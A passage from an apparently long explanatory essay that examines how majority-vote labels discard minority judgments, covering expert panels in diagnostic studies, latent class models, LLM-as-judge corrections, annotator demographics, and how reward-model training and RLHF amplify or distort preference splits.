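A later study, *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025, *BMC Medical Research Methodology*), allowed the experts to differ. It simulated 1,944 scenarios, 1,000 times each. Every expert on a panel saw the same four test results and gave a probability that the patient was ill. In many scenarios these probabilities varied around the correct one, either at random or because an expert always rated certain results too high or too low. The panel combined the probabilities, for example by taking the mean, and called the patient ill if the combined probability passed a threshold of 20, 50 or 80 percent.

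Surprisingly, the number of experts made no difference on average. The mean squared error in the new test's sensitivity was 0.007 for panels of two, three and ten, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 percentage points. More patients didn't help either, but better evidence did. A true sensitivity of 80 percent appeared as 48.5 to 73.4 percent when the panel's four tests were 70 percent accurate, and as 60.1 to 77.4 percent when they were 80 percent accurate. (The specificity results are harder to interpret, because the abstract gives the new test's true specificity as 70 percent and the methods section gives it as 80.)

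The jury theorem doesn't apply here, because ten experts who read the same four results are all misled when those results are misleading. Averaging their opinions removes their personal quirks but not the error they share. Similarly, ten annotators who read a piece of code without running it may all miss the same bug, so a developer would do better to pay one of them to run it.

Errors in sensitivity were largest at the 20 percent threshold, where the panel labels many healthy people as ill. One overconfident expert, whose estimates were always too close to 0 or 1, slightly reduced the average error but roughly doubled the largest error.

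### Keeping the probability

Although these experts gave probabilities, the panel turned them into a yes or a no. In a thesis chapter labelled as work in progress, Jenniskens tried keeping the probabilities. A panel estimated how likely each of 306 patients with a suspected infection at an emergency department in Utrecht was to have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For 57 percent of the patients, the estimate was between 20 and 80 percent, so yes-or-no labels would have hidden much of the panel's doubt.

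Jenniskens used the panel's judgments to assess SIRS, a rule that counts warning signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat. With yes-or-no labels, the rule's sensitivity was 91 percent. Two ways of using the probabilities instead gave 74 percent and 99 percent.

The method that gave 74 percent counts each patient as partly septic and partly not, in proportion to the panel's estimate. If the panel thinks sepsis is 80 percent likely and the rule is positive, the method counts 0.8 of a correct result and 0.2 of a false alarm. That works only if the panel has already taken into account everything the rule could reveal. Suppose the panel gives ten patients a probability of 50 percent each, and a perfect test is positive for exactly the five who are ill. The method would count those five results as 2.5 correct results and 2.5 false alarms, so the perfect test would look no better than a coin toss.

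The method that gave 99 percent measures how much more often the rule is positive as the panel's probability rises, and uses that trend to estimate the missing counts. Both methods require the panel's probabilities to be accurate as a group, so that 80 of every 100 patients rated at 80 percent have sepsis. Nobody can check this without the true diagnoses, which the panel was supposed to replace. Jenniskens doubts that sensitivity and specificity are still useful when so many patients remain in doubt.

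### Inferring a hidden truth

Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests using a fixed rule, such as "ill if any test is positive". But with five independent tests of 95 percent specificity, this rule would label 23 percent of healthy people as ill. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* shows that adding tests can make the combined reference less accurate, and favours latent class models.

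A latent class model treats the true state of each patient as hidden and infers it from the way several tests or judges agree. If two doctors usually agree and a third often differs from both, the likeliest explanation is that the third makes more mistakes. For three judges, the model assumes that

P(all three say "ill") = p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

Each of the eight combinations of answers has a similar equation. Software looks for the values of p, Se and Sp that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. With three judges there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies (the eighth follows from the others), which is just enough to find the unknowns. With two judges there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies, so many solutions would fit.

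Multiplying the terms is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true state. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) describes a check of this assumption using simulated data on 500 patients and five diagnostic tests, four of them similar. Treating the fifth test as perfect, although it missed about 35 percent of cases, made the specificity of the others look 10 to 20 points too low. Latent class models avoided most of this bias. But when the four similar tests shared errors among ill patients and the model did not account for this, its 95 percent intervals for their sensitivity contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time.

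The researchers therefore recommend allowing for shared errors even when nobody is sure they exist. This doesn't fully solve the problem. Subtil and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with different assumptions about shared errors fitted the data equally well but gave different accuracy estimates. Choosing between them takes knowledge from outside the data, such as how the tests work.

### Scoring a model against consensus labels

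The same arithmetic applies when developers use an AI judge to mark a model's answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time will score 60 percent, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time will score 84 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting the score using the judge's error rates, estimated from a human-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the apparent order of two nearly tied models. It also advises against assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

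This correction treats the human labels as the truth, so if those are majority labels on disputed questions, it moves the scores closer to the majority's opinion.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, of which 800 depend on facts and 200 resemble the grief prompt. The consensus label favours the secular reply in all 200, although 40 percent of people prefer the religious one. One model gets every fact right and picks the religious reply in 80 of the 200, so it scores 920. Another gets 40 facts wrong but always picks the secular reply, so it scores 960. The second model scores higher because it shares the panel's taste, while the first model's 80 religious replies are marked wrong even though they are defensible.

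Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of this problem to how developers ask the question. If six of ten annotators choose response A and four choose B, the six may find B unacceptable and the four may find A unacceptable, or all ten may accept either response and have picked one because they had to. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the votes alone can't distinguish these cases, even if nobody makes a mistake. Annotators therefore need an option for "both are reasonable".

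The researchers then compared five older AI models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge that best matched the majority labels was 34 percent worse than the best of the five at deciding which comments to suppress. This figure depends on an assumption, because the dataset didn't record which other answers annotators would have accepted. The loss appeared only when the researchers assumed that at least 30 percent of annotators who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". At 20 percent or less, choosing the judge that best matched the majority labels also gave the best judge for suppressing comments.

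A "both" option helps with annotators who would accept either response. But Ruth, who wanted the model to refuse the video game question, would still mark only the refusal as reasonable, and Carl might mark only the answer.

### When there is no hidden truth to find

Latent class models fail more seriously when annotators differ in values. For example, five annotators might each judge hundreds of grief prompts, always choosing between a secular and a religious reply. Three of them pick the secular reply 90 percent of the time, and the other two pick it 20 percent of the time. A latent class model would fit these votes very well because they depend on a hidden state, which is which reply is secular. But the developer would interpret that state as which reply is truly better, and would conclude that three annotators are 90 percent accurate and two are 20 percent accurate.

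The votes fit the opposite conclusion equally well. If the religious reply is always better, the two annotators are 80 percent accurate and the other three are 10 percent accurate. Researchers can rule out one of these solutions by assuming that every judge does better than chance, as they did in the 2023 simulation. That assumption is reasonable for a blood test, but here no solution makes all five annotators better than chance. The model would probably treat the smaller group as guessing, so the majority would again decide the label, and each annotator would also get an accuracy score.

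Those scores could do more harm than a simple vote. A developer who uses them to decide which annotators to keep would drop the two religious annotators first, and every later comparison would then lack their votes too. The developer can avoid this by fitting such a model only to comparisons with a checkable answer, such as whether a link works or the code runs.

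## Which judgments a majority label removes

When a developer reduces the five marks on the grief prompt to the label A, nobody can tell that two annotators chose B, who those two were, or whether some of the five would have accepted either reply. A developer can avoid one of these losses without avoiding the others. A soft label of 0.6, for example, shows how large the minority was but not who was in it.

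Who was in the minority matters because the same split can arise in very different ways. Suppose five annotators judge 100 grief prompts and favor the secular reply three to two every time. The same two religious annotators may have lost all 100 votes, or each of the five may have lost 40. Every soft label is 0.6 in both cases. But if the same two people always lose, the majority labels leave out a viewpoint altogether. This also weakens Coyne's defense of majority rule, which relies partly on the losers having a chance to win other votes.

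### When several answers are acceptable

One could reasonably date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that choosing one winner can discard an equally valid answer.

They tested the idea on prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work, based on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. Three language models each wrote a response to every prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained each mark. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts, which produced 963 ratings.

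On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted response would discard another that also had majority support. Chua and colleagues call this support "hidden consensus" and think it often reflects different cultural, historical or regional ways of reading a prompt.

The count alone doesn't establish that. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65 percent. Suppose that every rating were independent, with a 64.9 percent chance of "acceptable". Then

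P(at least two of three participants accept a response) = 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ ≈ 0.717

P(at least two of three responses get that majority) = 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ ≈ 0.805

Independent ratings would produce about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. The result is similar under a stricter rule that counts only responses all three participants accepted. About 20 prompts would have two or more such responses by chance, and 23 did.

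The 79 percent therefore follows from how readily participants accepted responses. Different cultural perspectives could have produced it, but so could participants who found most responses good enough. The count is also a poor measure of cultural conflict. If two responses each have the support of two out of three people, at least one person must have accepted both. If participants had split into camps that accepted only their own side's answer, no prompt could have had two majority-supported responses.

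Chua and colleagues checked whether some participants had accepted responses indiscriminately. Responses accepted by participants who accepted many were about as likely to have majority support as those accepted by others (a correlation of −0.09). But independent ratings would show the same pattern, because a response accepted by one participant has about an 88 percent chance of being accepted by at least one of the other two, however many responses the first participant accepts.

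Another of their results probably comes from how ties were broken. When they kept one winner per prompt, response A won 57 times, B won 36 times and C won 14 times, although participants had accepted B slightly more often than A. They conclude that choosing a single winner distorts which responses look most popular. But 44 of the prompts had a tie for first place. If the ratings were independent and ties went to the earlier letter, A would win about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14.

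Whatever their reasons, participants accepted more than one response 70 percent of the time. The forced choices that Guerdan and colleagues criticize would have hidden this. Developers benefit from knowing that people would be happy with either of two replies, because the model could then give either one.

### What the written reasons add

Chua and colleagues summarize participants' reasons for four of the prompts with hidden consensus. One prompt was about a village proverb. All three participants accepted a response with practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. The acceptance count couldn't have shown that this second response offered a different reading based on local culture.

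Another prompt was about solidarity with Gaza at work. Two participants accepted a second response because it balanced moral principle with career obligations and gave realistic options. This reason is sensible, but people in any country might give it.

These reasons suggest that some participants read closely and that some discarded responses offered something distinct. Four examples chosen by the researchers can't show how common this was among the 85 prompts. One model was supposed to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view, but on sensitive prompts all three sometimes gave cautious answers. Some participants may therefore have accepted several because the responses differed little. Someone who didn't know which responses had won could read all the written reasons and count how many describe a different view of the question.

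### Hiring experts or crowdworkers

A majority also depends on whom the developer hires. In Jha's comparison of MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the 2,885 items where neither the pair of crowdworkers nor the pair of experts was split. They gave different labels on 23.6 percent of those items if ties count as a separate label.

Comparisons where the two members of each pair agree are probably easier than most, so Jha treats 9.2 percent as a minimum. In MT-Bench, another dataset, the creators and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 similar items. Differences in expertise may not explain all of this disagreement. Each MultiPref pair is only two people, and a second pair of crowdworkers might also have reversed some of the first pair's choices.

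The ranking of MultiPref's six models stayed the same because these differences largely offset one another, much as in the drug trials. Switching from experts to crowdworkers still changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Two neighboring models swap ranks when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between their win rates. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, the ranking changed in 28 percent of the samples, so it was somewhat lucky that it did not change in the original data.

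Adding models to the same range of win rates narrows the gaps between them. The table assumes the models are evenly spaced. Its last column gives Jha's estimates, and the column before it uses the same 2.6-point figure.

| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that one pair swaps | Chance that any model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

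Ten ranked models form nine neighboring pairs, and if each pair has a 20 percent chance of swapping, all nine are unlikely to keep their order. These estimates assume that models shift independently, an assumption Jha could check on only six models. A swap between two nearly tied models may not matter much.

### The border between offensive and hateful

HateXplain contains social media posts rather than model responses, but it records individual votes and some evidence of the reasons for them. Three crowdworkers labeled each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the crowdworkers disagreed on almost half of the posts. In their test set, 42.6 percent of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes.

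They read this as a sign that annotators draw the line between offense and hatred in different places. The percentage alone is weak evidence for that. "Offensive" is the middle label, and even careless annotators would mostly confuse neighboring labels, so about half of their disputes might fall on each side of "offensive."

The highlighted words are more informative. For each pair of annotators on these borderline posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that either had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Many annotators seem to have noticed the same evidence and judged it differently. However, even an annotator who skims the rest of a post can easily spot a slur, and the annotators may have understood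 "hate speech" differently, which a clearer definition could fix.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to label the posts. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged those outputs to get a final answer.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
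|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on hate/offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those disputes | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The model with separate outputs had the widest gap and the lowest accuracy on borderline posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method can't fix the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels.

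The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because "accuracy" here means matching the majority label. If a post's three annotators split two to one, one of them chosen at random would match the majority label only 67 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent on a unanimous post. The people who created the labels would therefore have a 33-point accuracy gap between unanimous and split posts, which is wider than any model's.

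Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging the 106 outputs also combines the annotators' views again at the last step. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the separate outputs had learned individual annotators' views.

The confidence figures are a better reason to keep the votes. On borderline posts, where annotators had disagreed, the model trained on majority labels was on average 71 percent confident when it missed the majority answer. The model trained on individual annotators' labels was much less confident.

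### Who loses the vote

HateXplain has no information about annotators' backgrounds, so the minority in that study is whoever was outvoted on a particular item. Other researchers have asked whether annotators from certain social groups are outvoted more often.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and argues that consensus "typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective." The studies behind such claims often report smaller and less consistent effects than this suggests.

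Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority label. In a dataset of judgments about whether texts were positive, kappa averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. They found no significant difference between men and women, or between liberals, moderates and conservatives. This supports Munir's claim about White annotators but not the one about men.

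The racial difference is also small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55 percent of the time. The significance test also needs some caution because it may have counted some people more than once. Its reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators.

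Differences between individuals were much larger. About a third of the annotators in that dataset had very low agreement with the majority. In a separate emotion dataset, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority's labels for disgust. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that some of these people may have been careless or misunderstood the task. But the others hold views that majority labels regularly leave out, and it may be hard to identify them by race or gender.

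Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses to prompts about gender on five qualities. They then tested whether ratings of each quality differed by the raters' gender, age, politics or ethnicity. Seven of the 20 combinations of trait and quality showed a significant difference.

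| Quality rated | Group compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, with women | 18% lower |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, with women | 21% lower |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, with 18–30 | 41% lower |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, with liberals | 28% higher |
| Sensitivity | Black participants, with White | 58% higher |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, with liberals | 27% higher |
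| Emotional awareness | Black participants, with White | 44% higher |

These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and most likely describe odds. If so, the differences between groups are smaller than they sound. If 50 percent of women rated a response above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45 percent of men would. If 50 percent of White participants rated a response above some point for emotional awareness, about 59 percent of Black participants would. The effects might also be smaller with ordinary prompts, because Ali and colleagues used a model without safety filters to write the responses.

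People within the same group also disagreed a lot. Within the gender, political and ethnic groups that Ali and colleagues compared, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer therefore can't restore a missing viewpoint by hiring one person to speak for each group.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found even less sign of group differences. In each scenario, ten annotators chose the better of two actions or stayed neutral. Their overall tendency to choose actions that displayed a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. But groups with the same overall tendency can still disagree about particular scenarios. For example, two groups could each favor the assertive action in half of the scenarios but differ on which half.

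Small differences in opinion can still disappear when one group dominates the annotator pool. The annotators behind SBIC, a dataset about offensive posts, were 82 percent White and 4 percent Black, according to *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023). If a developer randomly assigns three people from such a pool to each post, Black annotators will form a majority on only about one post in 200. Raising their share to 13 percent would increase this to about one in 20. This is one reason *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that recruiting a more diverse pool isn't enough if majority voting discards the less common opinions.

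Munir and colleagues describe Jury Learning, a 2022 system that predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer choose who sits on the "jury." Changing the jury's makeup altered 14 percent of decisions about whether comments were toxic, so the choice of jury matters most for a limited set of contested comments.

Researchers know least about the groups most likely to be outvoted. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, such as Middle Eastern annotators (two people) and non-binary annotators (one person), because groups that small can't support a comparison. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which 42 percent of experiments dropped small groups during data preparation. Many datasets don't record annotators' identities, so nobody can check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

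### Careless, misinformed or prejudiced votes

One objection is that some minority votes should be removed, such as those from annotators who skimmed the responses, believed a false claim or disliked the people a prompt was about.

On a factual question, it is reasonable to suspect that the dissenter is wrong. If three annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each independently errs 10 percent of the time, the lone annotator in a two-to-one split is wrong in 90 percent of cases. The majority is wrong in the other 10 percent, as when retina specialists outvoted a colleague who had noticed a real lesion.

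Annotators in the majority can be careless too. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. If ordinary annotators are this inconsistent, some three-to-two majorities would have been reversed had the same people voted on a different day.

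The majority can also be the prejudiced or uninformed side. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Suppose two annotators miss a coded insult, but the third, who belongs to the targeted group, recognizes it. On another post, two annotators may object to an insult while the third approves of it out of prejudice. Majority voting discards the third annotator's label in both cases. The checks used on Ruth and Carl's dispute would help a developer tell the two posts apart, but only if the dissenting votes have been kept.

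A developer can keep a vote on record without endorsing it, just as a court publishes dissents without endorsing them. The developer can give the vote no weight and note that the annotator failed an attention check, relied on a false claim or broke a published rule against demeaning people for their religion. Others can then see and challenge that reason. Majority voting removes minority votes without recording a reason, whether they were thoughtful objections or accidental clicks.

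The objection is stronger when a developer trains on everything in the record. A soft label counts a bigoted vote as much as any other, so a model trained on it learns to give that view some weight. A developer who keeps the dissenting votes still has to decide separately how much each vote should count.

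## How lost votes affect the reward model and the trained model

Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to the grief prompt. Six prefer the secular reply A and four prefer the religious reply B. The developer can train a reward model on the single label A or on all ten votes.

### Six votes against four

Write d for the gap between the two replies' scores and σ(d) for the chance of A that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from it. Training adjusts d to reduce the loss. With only the majority label,

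loss = −log σ(d)

slope of the loss = σ(d) − 1

The slope is negative at every gap, so a wider gap always fits better. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never quite reaches zero. With all ten votes,

loss = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d))

slope of the loss = σ(d) − 0.6

The slope of the loss is now zero when σ(d) is 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Past that point, widening the gap adds more loss on the four votes for B than it removes on the six votes for A. The loss rises from 0.67 at the best gap to 0.93 at a gap of 2 and 2.01 at a gap of 5.

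In practice, scores stop growing because training ends or something else limits them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores, since the loss may otherwise have no minimum. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the majority label produces a gap of about 3.9, which corresponds to a predicted 98 percent probability that A is preferred. With a weight of 0.001, the gap is 5.8 and the probability is 99.7 percent. The ten votes produce a gap of about 0.40 in both cases. The strength of the preference predicted from the majority label therefore depends on a training setting and hardly at all on the annotators.

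Similar prompts also limit the gap, because a reward model tends to score them similarly even though their majority labels can differ. In a pool where 40 percent prefer religious replies, majorities of five annotators still choose the religious reply about 32 percent of the time. The best-fitting gap is then 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the individual votes. With 25 annotators per prompt, it rises to 1.7.

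### From a small lead to a near-certain reply

A reward model that has learned the 60:40 split correctly can still produce a language model that almost always gives reply A. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, but they penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with, so that it doesn't exploit flaws in the reward model. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y, π₀(y) for the same probability in the starting model, r(y) for the score and w for the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

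Σ π(y) r(y) − w Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. So the benefit of adding a little probability, which is r(y) − w log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − w, must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

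π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/w) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^(d/w)

With a gap of ln(1.5), the last factor is 1.5 to the power 1/w. If the starting model gives both replies equally often, a w of 1 makes the new odds 1.5 to 1, which is the original 60:40. A w of 0.1 makes them 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the secular reply 98 percent of the time. The table shows how often it gives A from three starting points.

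| Penalty weight | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% | 99.8% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this method preserves the vote shares only when the penalty weight is 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability. With no penalty, a 51:49 preference becomes 100:0. By the formula above, a weight of 0.1 turns 51:49 into about 60:40, and 0.01 turns it into 98:2.

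Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores the minority, "preference collapse". They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model, and found that the starting model usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so longer texts tend to have much lower probabilities. Comparing individual responses probably overstates how many viewpoints disappear, because the same viewpoint can be worded in many ways. A user who wants a religious reply cares about the total probability of all religious replies, however unlikely each wording is.

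It is also debatable whether a developer should want the model to keep the 60:40 split. Suppose users have the same preferences as the annotators and each asks once. A model that picks at random in proportion to the votes gives a user their preferred reply 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the secular reply does so 60 percent of the time. A model that asked grieving users about their beliefs could do better than either. Keeping the split makes more sense if the model is meant to show how many people prefer each option. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, for which it matters whether 20 or 90 percent of customers want the vegan one.

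### What the vote shares leave out

Vote shares don't show whether the same few people are repeatedly outvoted. If the same ten annotators split six to four on each of two prompts, the same four may have been outvoted twice, or eight may have been outvoted once each. For any given scores, the reward model's training loss is identical in both cases.

Vote shares also don't show how strongly people prefer a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a small example. Everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and the other half at −1, so B averages 1 and is better than A. In another population, the values are 1 and −3, so B averages −1 and is worse than A. B gets half the votes in both populations, so a method that uses only votes will give the same ranking both times and must be wrong about one of them.

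They also imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grants less often. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college.

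*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that anonymous votes can't reveal which response has the highest average value. But it also finds that knowing which judgments came from the same person helps. If all ten annotators choose A 60 percent of the time, each would choose A twice in a row 36 percent of the time. If six always choose A and four always choose B, 60 percent of annotators would choose A both times. Linked votes can therefore distinguish a group of undecided people from a divided one. The paper uses them to estimate how much people's values differ and to make an approximate correction to the training method.

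### Why the runner-up can win

With three or more responses, a reward model trained on everyone's votes can rank a response first even though most people prefer one of the others to it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace this to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when hidden context varies and each pair of responses is equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule, in its pairwise form, scores each option by how often it beats the others. The two rankings match because, at the best fit and without a penalty on large scores, the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. A response with more wins therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which responses it beat.

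*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| Color | Wins against the other two | Borda total |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 against green, 2 against blue | 7 |
| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 6 |
| Green | 2 against blue, 0 against red | 2 |

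Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, but red gets the most votes overall because it beats green unanimously. A reward model that fits one score per color to these fifteen votes scores red 0.31 above blue. It would predict that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. A language model that started with equal odds for each color and was trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then answer "red" about 95 percent of the time.

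Majority labels would have put blue first here, because blue beats both red and green. So a developer can't assume that keeping every vote always brings the ranking closer to what most people want. But red is a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five rank blue last. People can also manipulate a Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

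In another of their examples, the result is harder to defend as a compromise. Sixty percent of people value response X at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value response Y at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values response Z at 2. X has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z), and 60 percent of people prefer it to each alternative. But Y beats Z 90 percent of the time, which raises Y's overall win rate to 65 percent, compared with 60 percent for X, so the reward model ranks Y first. If the developer had left out Z, the reward model would have ranked X first.

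The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses the developer includes, and how often. Shirali and colleagues checked how common this is using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer and calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix altered the ranking on 306 questions (20 percent) and the top answer on 136 (9 percent). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling away from an even mix was enough to change the ranking. These are calculations from survey answers, since nobody compared the options in pairs, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to invented examples and that most rankings are stable.

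*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) proposes that Borda counting may be one reason some models seem to give "the safe average" answer. Shirali and colleagues show how this could happen with summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. However, it wins only 50.3 percent of its comparisons with the other two, so in this example the effect on a trained model would be small unless the penalty was very weak.

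If people's values vary around the average in the same way for every response, Borda counting ranks responses by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under fairly mild conditions. The assumption of equal variation may reasonably describe random carelessness, but it fits the grief prompt poorly if people feel strongly about the religious reply and find a bland one merely acceptable.

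Hidden context can also include the instructions an annotator followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5, an older language model, relabel half of the data by the opposite standard so that the prompt wouldn't indicate which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher on 52 percent of the pairs, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25 percent for one trained on the combined data. The relabeling deliberately made the problem worse, but a developer who mixes labels from two sets of instructions without recording which is which could create a similar problem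 by accident.

### How much users can lose on average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad the trained model can be for the average user. It defines distortion as the highest average value any model could have given users, divided by the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the value that was possible.

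In this model, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts those values into the probability that the user picks one response over another. The parameter β sets how reliably users pick the response they value more. When β is 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, the user picks the preferred response 62 percent of the time.

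Suppose that 20 percent of users value response X at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80 percent value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β at 5, X and every other response each win about half of their comparisons, even though the average user values X at 0.20 and each other response at only 0.08. The 20 percent already choose X nearly every time, so they can hardly add to its wins. A method that receives only one anonymous vote per person therefore can't identify X as the response with the highest average value.

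By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5, even with unlimited users. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It is designed to find a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the color example, it would always answer "blue". Ordinary RLHF has a higher worst case. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 when β is 5.

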